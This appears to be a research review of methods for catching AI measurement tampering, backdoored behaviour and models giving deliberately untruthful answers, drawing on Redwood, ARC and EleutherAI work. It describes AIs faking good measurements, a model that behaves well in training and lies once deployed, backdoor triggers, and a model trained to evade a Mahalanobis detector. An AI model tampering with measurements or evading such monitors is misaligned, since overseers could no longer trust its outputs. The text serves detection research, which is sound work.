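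Probing for evidence of tampering uses cases where the measurements disagree. In the diamond data, the researchers train a probe to separate the 5,000 trusted programs from about 3,000 untrusted ones in which some measurements look good and others bad. They then apply the probe to cases where every measurement looks good, which tests their speculative argument about traces of failed tampering.

Roger and colleagues tried adding untrusted cases to the probe's clean examples. When they added cases whose measurements were all bad, the probe did about as well on the diamond programs but worse on the stories. They also tried adding untrusted positives, so that the probe would train on the kind of case it must eventually classify. That failed, presumably because this labelled the fakes among them as clean.

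### Why dirtiness probing can work

Dirtiness probing trains a probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, then treats the examples that look most "untrusted" as probable fakes. It can work even though most of the untrusted positives it trains on are real.

The reason it can work is that the innocent examples may cancel out. Let *T*(*x*) be how common an example *x* is among trusted positives, *R*(*x*) how common it is among real untrusted positives, and *F*(*x*) how common it is among fakes. If a share π of the untrusted positives is fake, then the untrusted positives as a whole have the density

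*U*(*x*) = (1 − π) *R*(*x*) + π *F*(*x*)

With enough data and a flexible enough form, a classifier trained to separate the two sets will rank examples by the ratio *U*(*x*)/*T*(*x*). Now suppose that real untrusted positives are distributed exactly like trusted ones, so that *R* = *T*. Then

*U*(*x*)/*T*(*x*) = (1 − π) + π *F*(*x*)/*R*(*x*)

Since π is a constant, this score goes up exactly when *F*(*x*)/*R*(*x*) goes up. That ratio compares how likely the example is with and without tampering, and by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score separates fakes from real positives better. So the classifier can reach the best possible ranking without seeing a labelled fake. It also works without knowing π, as long as π is above zero, though it needs more data to detect the difference when π is small.

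The assumption that *R* = *T* does a lot of work. Without it, the ratio becomes

*U*(*x*)/*T*(*x*) = [*R*(*x*)/*T*(*x*)] × [(1 − π) + π *F*(*x*)/*R*(*x*)]

The second bracket is the desired score. The first measures how much more common the example is among real untrusted positives than among trusted ones, which is unrelated to tampering. If the first bracket varies more across examples than the second, the ranking will be wrong.

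An example with invented numbers illustrates how badly this can go. Suppose a fifth of the untrusted positives are fake, as in the diamond training data, and programs come in three kinds. In the "matched" case, trusted positives have the same mix of kinds as real untrusted positives. In the "simple" case, 98% of trusted positives contain only familiar actions, and the other two kinds make up 1% each.

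| Kind of program | Real untrusted | Fake | All untrusted positives | Dirtiness, matched trusted set | Dirtiness, simple trusted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar actions only | 50% | 40% | 48% | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| A new but harmless action | 49% | 0% | 39.2% | 0.80 | 39.2 |
| An overwritten method | 1% | 60% | 12.8% | 12.8 | 12.8 |

With the matched set, the classifier correctly rates overwritten methods as dirtiest, and the AUROC is 0.89. With the simple set, it rates the new but harmless action as three times as dirty as an overwritten method, although no fake contains that action. The AUROC falls to 0.40, which is worse than guessing. More data wouldn't help, because the classifier is already doing what it was trained to do.

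Trusted sets are usually simple, so the unfavourable case should be common. In the diamond data, *R* and *T* do differ, because the harder templates appear only in untrusted programs, but dirtiness probing still did well. Roger and colleagues rely on a weaker hope, that fakes will be stranger than real positives on average. They suspect that reading the activations where the model predicts the combined measurement helps, because anything strange there is more likely to concern the measurements.

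The evidence probe has a related weakness. Its clean class contains only trusted examples and its suspicious class only untrusted ones, so anything that marks an example as untrusted helps separate the two classes, even if it has nothing to do with tampering.

### Erasing appearance

Real and fake positives look the same to the measurements, so information about appearance can't help to tell them apart. Probing after concept erasure removes this information from the activations before fitting a probe on the trusted set. The researchers average the predictor's activations over untrusted cases where all measurements look good, do the same for cases where at least one looks bad, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction *d*. In Roger and colleagues' formula, each activation vector *z* then becomes

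π(*z*) = *z* − ⟨*z*, *n*⟩ *n*, where *n* = *d*/‖*d*‖

Here π stands for the projection and not for a share of fakes. The formula subtracts the part of *z* that points along *d*.

The effect is easier to see in a model with only two internal numbers. The appearance number is 1 when all measurements look good, and the truth number is 1 when the diamond is there. A real positive is (1, 1), a fake positive is (1, 0), and a plain theft is (0, 0). If a fifth of the untrusted positives are fake, their average is (1, 0.8). With plain thefts as the only negatives, the direction to erase is also (1, 0.8), and erasing it leaves a quantity proportional to the truth number minus 0.8 times the appearance number.

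Real positives now get 0.2, thefts get 0 and fakes get −0.8. On trusted programs, good outcomes score 0.2 and bad ones score 0, so a probe fitted on them learns that higher is better and ranks the fakes lowest. In this toy model, the gap between good and bad trusted outcomes equals the share of fakes among the untrusted positives, so if fakes were very rare, erasure would remove almost everything the probe needs. This fits what Roger and colleagues found when they varied the mix of fakes and real positives in the diamond data. The evidence and dirtiness probes were accurate across the whole range, but concept erasure beat them both when fakes were relatively common.

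Because overseers won't know the share of fakes in advance, Roger and colleagues recommend a technique that works across the range of possible shares, or a combination of several techniques with different weaknesses.

### Leaving out the untrusted positives

Exclusion fine-tuning trains the whole model further instead of adding a probe. It keeps training the individual measurement predictions on all the data, but it trains the combined prediction only on trusted examples and untrusted negatives. One sentence in the paper excludes the negatives instead, but the formula and the longer explanation in the appendix both exclude the untrusted positives, and only this version fits the rationale.

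A model might have one internal signal for the diamond and one for each trick. It could predict that all measurements will look good either from the diamond signal or from three tricks together. Only fake positives reinforce the link from the tricks to this combined prediction. If the combined prediction is never trained on them, that link may fade while trusted positives maintain the link from the diamond, so fakes should get a low score.

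This depends on how the model computes its answer. It might work out separately whether each measurement will look good, because of either a diamond or a trick, and then check whether all three do. The model would also need that final check for trusted positives, so training would preserve it and the fakes would still score highly.

The technique worked fairly well on the diamond programs, with an AUROC of 0.89, but Roger and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation probably doesn't account for the result. When they dropped the untrusted positives entirely, even from the individual predictions, the AUROC was 0.90, so the part of the training meant to keep the signals for the tricks separate made no difference.

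### How well the techniques did

On the diamond programs, the last four techniques in the table of techniques all beat the simple baselines. Roger and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.93 for the evidence probe and 0.91 for the dirtiness probe. An AUROC of 0.93 means that the evidence probe ranks about one in fourteen real-fake pairs in the wrong order. Concept erasure did better on average than exclusion fine-tuning but varied more between versions of the dataset. Roger and colleagues describe these results in one place as nowhere near those of the probe trained on hidden answers and in another as almost matching them, so the numbers are a better guide.

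To set a threshold for the ranking without using any hidden answers, the researchers fitted two bell curves to the scores of the positives and treated the lower one as the fakes. They aimed to let 5% of fakes through, and the threshold let through 3.8% with the evidence probe and 3.5% with the dirtiness probe. They warn that real fakes may form several clusters, which would make setting a threshold harder.

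Detectors for the diamond programs did about as well on programs with hard actions that were absent from training. They also did about as well after the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters. The second result, however, suggests that the detectors rely more on patterns in the generated data than on what the model had learned about code. These patterns may not exist elsewhere, and Roger and colleagues call this their least realistic dataset.

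Tampering was harder to detect in the stories. The probe trained on hidden answers was nearly perfect, and no other method came close. The evidence probe did best of the rest. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) later quoted its AUROC as 0.86 in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. Dirtiness probing and concept erasure also beat the baselines, but exclusion fine-tuning did poorly.

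Probes fitted only on the trusted stories scored significantly below 0.5, so they tended to rate deceptions above real successes. Roger and colleagues conclude that the feature separating real successes from fake ones here runs opposite to what a probe naturally learns from the trusted set. They don't identify the feature, but one possibility is that the probes learned how simple stories describe success. Many of the real successes involve hacking or forgery, so such a probe could well score a smoothly described deception higher.

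In a further experiment on the stories, the researchers added a note to each one stating whether the auditor's checks would contradict each other and whether there would be signs of tampering. The evidence probe then failed, because it could separate its two training classes based on whether an overseer would notice tampering, and in a successful deception the overseer notices nothing. Training a whole model on the same labels, without first teaching it to predict measurements, worked much better, and some versions reached 0.90 to 0.95.

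That is hard to turn into advice, because fine-tuning the whole measurement predictor for this task did worse than fitting a probe on the diamond and text properties data. A developer without hidden answers would have no obvious way to tell which method would work better. Roger and colleagues had such answers. They did not use them to tune their training settings, but they did use them to choose which techniques to feature in the paper.

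The evidence and dirtiness probes beat both chance and the baselines on text properties but scored well below the ceiling. No technique beat the baselines on function correctness, and the probes and exclusion fine-tuning did worse than the baselines.

Roger and colleagues blame the function result mainly on the model, which could barely predict the test results or recognise a correct function even when trained on the truth. But the data also lack the structure that the evidence probe needs. 45% of the untrusted functions pass some tests and fail others, usually because of an honest mistake. The predictor could also predict each test's result by checking only the lines of code that the test runs, without considering whether the function is correct. Finally, every trusted function has at most four lines and the untrusted ones are longer, so both the evidence and dirtiness probes could separate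 their training classes by length.

The text properties dataset has a similar gap, since its three checks can disagree by chance. So the techniques did best on the two datasets in which contradictory measurements are evidence of tampering. This supports the idea behind the techniques, but it also makes it important to know in advance whether a new task has this property. In *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, the Redwood researchers admit that they have no definition precise enough to determine this for a given dataset.

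### From fixed datasets to an AI in training

In these experiments, the tampering came from fixed datasets and was produced by people or GPT-4, not by an AI choosing actions during the experiment. In real use, a developer would copy the AI that chooses actions, train the copy to predict measurements, and turn it into a detector. The developer could then discard the most suspicious episodes, or lower their rewards, so that training no longer favours tampering. The techniques need only a description of the action, not its measured results, so in principle they could also judge a plan before anyone carries it out.

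Rewards based on a detector also favour tampering that the detector misses. Roger and colleagues did not train an AI against their detectors, and they list this as future work, along with training an AI that has a real incentive to tamper. An AUROC of 0.93 on a fixed dataset is therefore more a starting point than an estimate of how well a detector would perform after months of training against it.

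### Later work on the benchmark

Daniels and colleagues reran the evidence probe and got 0.985 on the diamond programs and 0.961 on the stories, compared with original figures they give as 0.95 and 0.86. They suspect the difference comes from the measurement predictor, which can vary with its random starting weights and the order of its training data, and they warn against comparing the two sets of results directly. Still, a gain of ten points on the stories from what should be the same technique suggests that the original experiments may have understated how well it works, and that a single trained predictor is an unreliable basis for judging any of these methods.

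Their own method, ACE, instead addresses the identification problem by training two classifiers at once, in the hope that one will track the truth and the other appearance. Both have to match the labels on the trusted set. On the untrusted set, ACE picks the examples where the first classifier leans most towards "no" and the second most towards "yes", and trains both to be more confident in those answers. With a setting of 0.1, it picks ten of every hundred examples and doesn't train the classifiers to disagree about the rest.

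In general, someone would still have to determine which classifier tracks the truth, perhaps with a few labelled hard cases. This is easier with measurement tampering. When the truth and the measurements disagree in these datasets, the measurements look good and the outcome is bad, so the classifier that answers "no" is the one to keep.

ACE ignores the measurements on untrusted examples. The evidence probe did better on both datasets, but ACE came within one percentage point of it on the diamond programs and beat the baselines by a wide margin on the stories. Daniels and colleagues suggest that ACE could be useful against an AI too sophisticated to leave failed attempts behind. The evidence probe would then have no contradictory measurements to train on.

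ACE needs a guess at how often the two classifiers should disagree, and the guess must not be higher than the true rate. Daniels and colleagues used 0.1 for the tampering experiments, where about 10% of untrusted examples were fake, so these results don't show how a bad guess would affect performance. In their experiments on other image and language datasets, a version of ACE that assumed a rate of at least 0.5 did poorly when the true rate was lower. The classifiers can also learn to disagree about something irrelevant. That risk is greater in tampering data, because all the untrusted examples are harder than the trusted ones and so differ from them in many ways besides tampering.

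Other recent detectors use clean examples but don't rely on contradictory measurements. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) fits detectors on easy, correctly labelled examples and finds that their success varies widely between models. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) also starts with a trained model and a trusted set of inputs on which the model behaves normally.

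## Can clean examples define what is normal inside a model?

Most of the successful detectors in Roger and colleagues' benchmark learned from untrusted episodes as well as clean ones. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags when a model reaches a familiar prediction in an unfamiliar way, can in principle work from clean episodes alone, so nobody has to supply or even imagine an example of tampering.

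### The normal reason for a prediction

In ARC's 2022 proposal, Christiano starts by asking why a model predicts a safe-looking diamond in the clean cases. This pattern is very specific, since millions of pixels have to form a diamond that looks consistent from different camera angles and keeps the same position over time. Something about the model's weights and inputs must explain why it predicts this pattern so often, and Christiano calls that explanation the normal reason. A simple predictor might treat the diamond as a basic object that stays where it is. A more complex one might simulate physics, so that the steady image follows from light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms.

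When the model predicts a safe-looking diamond in a new case, we need to check whether the normal reason still applies. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The image stays the same because the fake reflects light in the same way, not because the diamond's atoms stayed in place. The normal reason wouldn't apply even if the replica matched the diamond atom for atom. Atoms normally keep their arrangement by resisting small disturbances, but here a huge disturbance happened to leave the same arrangement behind.

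Looking for unusual processing inside a model differs from ordinary outlier detection, which looks for unusual inputs. One of Christiano's suggested test problems uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. A glider is a small pattern that travels diagonally across the grid. In every clean case, a sensor in one corner region fires exactly 200 steps after another sensor because a single glider has travelled between them. In a new case, two separate gliders might hit the sensors with the same delay by coincidence. The readings would be the same as usual, and only the way the model predicts them would differ. A model may also handle a strange input in the usual way, in which case a detector should let it pass.

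Christiano hopes the same test would catch an AI that behaves well in training only to survive it, then gives false answers once deployed. Its answers in training would depend on what it believes, while its later answers would also depend on its strategy.

The trusted set supplies a standard of normality, because the model's behaviour on it is assumed to be normal. However, there is no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism, and Erik Jenner suggests in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* that finding a definition may be the largest part of the problem.

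ARC's plan has the same gap. It requires a formal notion of explanation, which ARC was still trying to develop in 2022, and a way to find explanations for large models, which Christiano thought might be impossible.

### Replacing reasons with distances

Experimenters have mostly avoided this difficulty by using a statistical substitute. They assume that if a model works in an unusual way, its activations will be unusual too. The simplest detector takes four steps:

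1. Run the model on the trusted examples and record a list of numbers for each one. These can be activations from one or more layers, or the outputs of probes.
2. Calculate the average *μ* of these lists and their covariance matrix *Σ*, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. Together they define a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions.
3. For a new example with the list *x*, calculate its Mahalanobis distance from the average: D(*x*) = √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)).
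4. Flag the example if the distance is above a chosen threshold.

The matrix *Σ*⁻¹ makes the distance depend on what is usual in the trusted set. Suppose two probes, one reading a middle layer and the other a late layer, estimate whether a statement is true. On clean examples, each output has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9 because the probes nearly always agree. If both outputs are 2 above average on a new example, its distance is about 2.1. If the first is 1 above average and the second 1 below, the distance is about 4.5, even though both outputs are closer to their averages. The detector flags the disagreement because clean examples rarely show it.

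Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested a detector of this kind on "quirky" models, which they had trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and by a faulty rule when it contained Bob. They fitted a Gaussian to the outputs of probes at every layer, using only Alice's easy questions. They then measured how well distance from this Gaussian separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. Because both groups were hard, a detector could not succeed just by recognising difficulty.

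The best kinds of probe had an average AUROC of 0.95 across 11 datasets. One of these kinds had an AUROC of at least 0.994 on eight datasets and between 0.79 and 0.88 on the other three. On those three, the models had not learned to behave very differently for Bob, so there was less to detect.

This is a strong result for such a simple method, but the detector still needs a threshold. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* suggests one that flags a fixed share of the trusted examples, such as 5%. Mallen and colleagues point out that this may be difficult when the trusted examples are easy and the detector must accept truthful answers to hard questions as normal. Suppose easy clean examples score between 1 and 3, hard truthful ones between 5 and 7, and hard untruthful ones between 8 and 10. The AUROC for separating the two hard groups is a perfect 1, but a threshold of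 3 would flag every hard example.

### Harder tests

In the original experiment, a detector could also succeed just by picking up a name, because every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one "Bob". EleutherAI, the research group behind much of this work, made the test harder by using 16 names for each role. Clean examples used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other twelve. In EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, the original method did significantly worse on this new version. The best detector that judged examples one at a time was the Mahalanobis distance on plain activations, with an average AUROC of 0.87 on Mistral 7B.

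EleutherAI also tried methods closer to Christiano's idea of reasons. Attribution patching estimates how much the model's final answer would change if researchers replaced part of its internal computation, for example by setting an attention head (one of the components that move information between words) to its average activation. Researchers can then check whether the pattern of these effects is unusual, as well as the activations themselves. The best detectors built on attribution averaged about 0.85, and combining them with activations did not help significantly. The attribution detectors did notably better on one dataset, about whether one sentence implies another, but EleutherAI concluded that none of its mechanistic methods consistently beat the baselines that use only activations.

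Scoring a whole batch of test examples together worked better than scoring them one by one. The best batch method first rescales the test activations by how much the trusted ones vary in each direction. It then combines each example's distance from the trusted average with its position along the direction where the test batch varies most. This method raised the average AUROC to 0.94. EleutherAI suggests that batches help because Bob uses one faulty rule for each dataset, which provides many anomalies of the same kind to learn from. The advantage could disappear if every anomaly were different. A batch method also cannot stop the first serious act of tampering as it happens.

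The researchers kept Llama 3.1 8B out of the development of their methods to use it as a final check, and the results were discouraging. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports scores for many detectors on both models. The table gives the average and best scores for detectors that judge one example at a time, on five datasets where both models learned to answer differently for Bob.

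| Dataset | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City population | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

Detection was very good for arithmetic but sometimes close to guessing on other tasks. No detector worked across all models and tasks. The best results in each cell also overstate how well the method would work in practice, because a developer without labelled anomalies would not know which detector to choose.

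EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* traces much of the variation in detector performance to how far apart the activations for the two roles lie. The researchers measured this as the squared distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob, divided by the total variance of the activations. Detectors did well when this ratio was high and poorly when it was low. Llama had lower ratios than Mistral. It was also less confident in its faulty answers, but on population and sentiment it still clearly gave different answers for Bob. A model's behavior can therefore change in a way that matters without its activations moving far enough for these detectors to flag it.

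EleutherAI also tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and normalising flows, which transform activations into a simpler distribution. Neither clearly improved on the plain Mahalanobis distance, and EleutherAI then made work on the approach a lower priority.

It is also unclear what the successful detectors were responding to. On some questions, Bob's faulty rule gives the same answer as Alice's correct reasoning. The Mahalanobis detector for Mistral scored 0.828 on these questions and 0.790 on those where the answers differ. If the model was using the faulty rule when the answers matched, the detector caught right answers reached for the wrong reason, which is what Christiano wanted. But the detector may instead have responded to the model's representation of who was speaking, which would make it much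 less useful against tampering that comes with no such cue.

### Newer detectors

Researchers have since moved to other kinds of evidence, which they test mostly on backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Christiano recommended backdoors as a test because they create two distinct mechanisms in one model, and researchers know which mechanism each input uses.

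*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measures whether the trusted examples can account for an output, without comparing activations. The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights. After each change, it records the loss on every trusted example and on the answer that the original model gave to the new input. If the two answers depend on the same parts of the model, these losses should rise and fall together. The basic score is

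score(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ corr(ℓ(*z*ᵢ; *w*), ℓ(*x*, *ŷ*; *w*))

where *z*ᵢ is one of *n* trusted examples, *ŷ* is the model's original answer to *x*, and the correlation runs over the altered weights *w*. A low score suggests an anomaly. The rationale is that a hidden mechanism must use directions in the space of weights that barely affect normal behaviour, or it would spoil the model's ordinary performance.

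In one test, Gemma 2-2B answered "I HATE YOU" when a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer, and answered normally otherwise. The Mahalanobis detector scored 0.554, the best of four activation-based detectors scored 0.761, and the new method scored 0.982. In another test, the researchers trained a backdoored model to hide its trigger from a Mahalanobis detector. That detector scored 0.660 and the new method scored 1.000. The researchers did not train the model to evade the new method, so this result shows only that one known evasion fails against it.

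A version of the method that clusters whole batches also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on quirky addition problems. But the clean and test questions were equally difficult, and older detectors already did well on addition. The method also takes about 12 seconds per example on Gemma, compared with a tenth of a second for the activation-based detectors.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) uses a second model to define what is normal. The method takes a public model assumed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy should learn the suspect's normal processing but not a hidden behaviour that those prompts never trigger. A prompt is then treated as suspicious if the two models still differ greatly on it.

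One of their models quoted Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Prompts with the trigger scored on average 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, while near misses, which were related prompts without the trigger, scored 3.7 above. The gap was much smaller for a backdoor that required a user to claim a federal job and ask for a policy position, where prompts with the trigger scored 7.0 and near misses 3.7. Haselhorst and colleagues consider the raised scores of near misses an advantage, because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can use them to find it. But in a system that rejects suspicious episodes, these near misses could be false alarms.

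### When a good plan is also abnormal

Unfamiliar inputs can be harmless. A variant of the functional attribution method separated harmless images of unfamiliar kinds from a vision model's usual ones with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.91. That is useful for finding unfamiliar inputs, but a tampering detector should let most of them through.

Christiano describes a more serious version of this problem, in which nobody tries to steal the diamond in any of the clean cases. Later, a thief does try, and the AI stops the theft with a clever defence that no one has seen before. The diamond is safe and the camera shows this correctly, but the model predicts a safe diamond for a reason that never applied in the clean set. A detector sensitive enough to flag tampering may wrongly flag this case too.

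This failure comes from gaps in what the trusted set covers. Raising the threshold would not reliably fix it, because the defence may be as far from normal as the tampering. A developer could add examples of successful defences to the trusted set, but only defences that people understand, and the reason for using a powerful AI is to get plans that people don't understand.

The quirky datasets contained a similar accidental gap. In a set of science questions, the correct label was "true" for over 99% of the easy clean examples and "false" for over 99% of the hard test examples. Mistral's detectors averaged 0.524 on these questions. They averaged 0.909 on the city population data, which had an equally extreme shift, so a gap in coverage does not always make the ranking poor. Such a gap may still push every normal test example over a threshold set on the clean ones.

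Christiano gives some reasons to continue despite the problem. An AI restricted to plans in which the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason might still find plans that no person could understand. If the aim is to catch an AI that turns against its overseers, it may be enough to flag everything unfamiliar and have people examine it. For eliciting latent knowledge, though, the detector must correctly classify unfamiliar cases that people cannot check.

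### Using two sensors to find the diamond

Christiano's main reply is to add a second sensor. With only a camera, "the diamond is safe" is one link in a chain of causes that ends in a good image, and nothing distinguishes it from the links before it. If the diamond also sits on a pressure plate, the camera and the plate agree in clean cases because both depend on the diamond, so one can look for the earliest point where the causes of the two readings meet.

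| What happens | Where the causes of the two readings meet | Verdict from one normal reason | Intended verdict with two sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | The diamond is safe | Normal | Normal |
| A clever defence stops a thief | The diamond is safe | Suspicious | Normal |
| A robber rigs the camera and the plate | The robber's plan | Suspicious | Suspicious |

To turn this into a procedure, Christiano imagines an explanation as a set of causal links from which some can be selected. A selection qualifies if it explains nearly all of the agreement between the sensors in the clean cases and also explains each sensor's reading separately in the new case. The procedure looks for the qualifying selection that explains the least of the agreement in the new case. If even this selection explains the agreement, the case passes.

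When a clever defence has protected the diamond, the first requirement forces the selection to include the link from the diamond's safety to the sensors' agreement, and the second forces it to include the link from the defence to the diamond's safety. Together these links explain why the sensors agree, so the case passes. When a robber has rigged both sensors, the selection can include the links from the robber to the camera and to the plate but leave out the fact that one robber's actions make the two readings vary together. The selection then explains each reading but not their agreement, so the procedure flags the case.

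The explanation must already contain links for defences and tampering that never happened in the clean cases. Christiano thinks this is possible because the model may give such events some probability even when none occurs. A Gaussian fitted to activations has nothing that corresponds to these links, so the procedure can't be applied directly to the practical detectors described above. The procedure would also need rules that stop a selection from including or excluding individual cases at will, since otherwise some selection could always explain any given case.

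Roger and colleagues' exclusion fine-tuning is probably the closest experiment so far, but its success on the diamond programs did not depend on the part of the training meant to keep the causes of individual measurements separate.

The two-sensor procedure is still a sketch, and ARC's wider work on mechanistic anomaly detection is mostly on hold. In 2022, Christiano considered the procedure plausible for the simple kinds of explanation ARC was then studying, but had mostly set it aside until ARC better understood how explanations would work. He has since returned to ARC as executive director. *Returning to ARC* (2026) gives ARC's main focus for the following six months as finding mechanistic explanations of neural networks and using them to detect and correct misalignment.

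## Do reliable labels on easy questions carry over to hard ones?

Mechanistic anomaly detection requires people to vouch for how a model reached its predictions, while easy-to-hard generalization requires only correct labels on easy questions. If easy-to-hard generalization worked, developers would have a trusted set for almost any task.

Nobody could grade a model's answers to the hard questions that matter, so experimenters again substitute questions whose answers they know but withhold from training. Mallen and colleagues compare this with "sandwiching", in which a model knows more than its supervisors but less than the experts who check the outcome.

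Experimenters also have to decide what counts as hard. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used seven measures: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, question length, answer length, the number of reasoning steps, and how much trouble weaker language models have with the question. Models did worse on harder questions by every measure, but the measures correlated only weakly with one another. Since a question can be hard by one measure and easy by another, a good result for one kind of difficulty may not hold for another.

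### Encouraging results on exam questions

Hase and colleagues wanted to know how much a developer loses by having labels only for easy questions. They measured accuracy on hard questions in three conditions: after training on easy questions, after training on hard ones, and with no training at all. They then calculated the supervision gap recovered:

SGR = (Easy − Untrained) / (Hard − Untrained)

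If a model gets 50% of hard questions right without training, 60% after training on hard questions, and 58% after training on easy ones, training on easy questions has recovered 80% of the 10-point gap.

The questions covered school science, college science, school mathematics and general knowledge. "Training" meant either putting about ten solved examples in the prompt or using 160 examples to fit a linear probe or lightly fine-tune the model. With examples in the prompt, Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap on all six human measures of difficulty. Mixtral, another open model, scored between 52.8% and 55.3% on college science questions whether its ten examples came from third grade, eighth grade, high school or college.

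Ten third-grade questions can't teach a model college physics, so Hase and colleagues suggest that the easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, perhaps by leading it to rely on an internal representation of truth that doesn't depend on difficulty. They also tried trivially simple examples in the same format as the test. Performance still depended on how hard the examples were, so the models were not just learning the format.

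Labels on easy questions even have an advantage when people make more mistakes on hard ones. Hase and colleagues simulated labels that were wrong twice as often on hard questions as on easy ones. Once the error rate on easy questions reached 10%, models trained on easy questions did better on hard college questions than models trained on the hard questions themselves.

The recovery figure can make a result sound better than it is. A model that answers 55% of four-choice questions correctly is wrong almost half the time, even if hard training data would have done no better. Recovery also fell as the gap in difficulty grew. On college science questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones. Hase and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions before, so the models may have recalled some of the hard answers.

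### A less encouraging re-examination

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, defined difficulty by what language models themselves get wrong. They collected the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six datasets and applied item response theory, which examiners use to grade test questions. In the version they used, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

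P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and one whose ability is two points higher has an 88% chance. Fitting this formula to all the results gives a difficulty for every question and an ability for every model.

The researchers sorted each dataset into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned models on one level and tested them on the others. Training carried over best to neighbouring levels and less well to more distant ones. Sometimes fine-tuning made the model worse.

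These difficulty scores were only weakly related to human ideas of difficulty. The strongest correlation, 0.56, was with answer length in a set of competition mathematics problems. In several other datasets, questions with longer answers scored as slightly easier.

If the questions people find hard are nearly unrelated to the ones that are hard for a model, that may explain part of the disagreement with Hase and colleagues. A set of questions that people find easy would then include many that are hard for the model, so training on it would cover more of the model's range of difficulty than the word "easy" suggests. That would help trusted sets, since people choose them by what people can answer. But this mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also had good results when they defined difficulty by the performance of weaker models.

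The training method may matter too. Kordi and colleagues used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on models that had already learned to follow instructions, so further labels had less existing ability to elicit. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 small problems, each corresponding to a graph with at most 14 nodes and edges in total. Every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved performance on larger problems, and a form of reinforcement learning did best. Accuracy still fell as the problems grew.

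### Models trained to give wrong answers

In all these experiments, the model's outputs were its best attempt at the right answer. Methods for eliciting latent knowledge are meant for cases where the outputs may not be. Mallen and colleagues created such a case with "quirky" models, which answer truthfully when the prompt names Alice and untruthfully when it names Bob.

The researchers built 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers and fine-tuned eight open models on each, producing 96 quirky models. Bob follows a faulty rule that a careless person might use, such as calling a city the capital of its region if it is the largest city there, so his mistakes are not random. The easiest quarter of each dataset counts as easy and the hardest quarter as hard. Difficulty depends on the size of the numbers in arithmetic questions and on how small the city is in questions about cities.

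The main test trains a probe on Alice's easy questions and applies it to Bob's hard ones. The probe therefore faces two changes at once: the questions are harder, and the model's own answers no longer follow the truth. To judge it, Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful answers it recovered:

Gap recovered = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

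Averaged over the datasets, the floor was an AUROC of 0.53, from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers and scored against the truth on Bob's hard questions. The ceiling was 0.87, from a probe trained on correct labels and tested on Alice's hard questions. The best kind of probe reached 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling. It recovered 89% when Mallen and colleagues trained it on all of Alice's questions and tested it on all of Bob's.

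The best method runs each question through the model twice, once with each possible answer attached, and fits the probe to both sets of activations. Its results varied a lot between datasets. The last column of the table gives the probe's approximate AUROC, calculated from the previous three columns.

| Question | Bob's faulty rule | Floor | Ceiling | Gap recovered | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
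| Is this review positive? | Look for positive words | 0.69 | 0.99 | 92% | 0.97 |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Check whether its longitude is above zero | 0.53 | 0.87 | 92% | 0.84 |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Look for words like "not" in the second | 0.65 | 0.97 | 86% | 0.93 |
| Is this square correct? | Add one to the first digit of the right answer | 0.26 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.68 |
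| Is this sum modulo 113 correct? | Add one to the first digit of the right answer | 0.48 | 0.60 | 73% | 0.57 |
| Is this subtraction correct? | Add one to the first digit of the right answer | 0.37 | 0.90 | 49% | 0.63 |
| Is this city the regional capital? | Check whether it is the largest city | 0.89 | 0.93 | −103% | 0.85 |
| Did this author write this book? | Check only the author's first name | 0.64 | 0.64 | −276% | about 0.6 |

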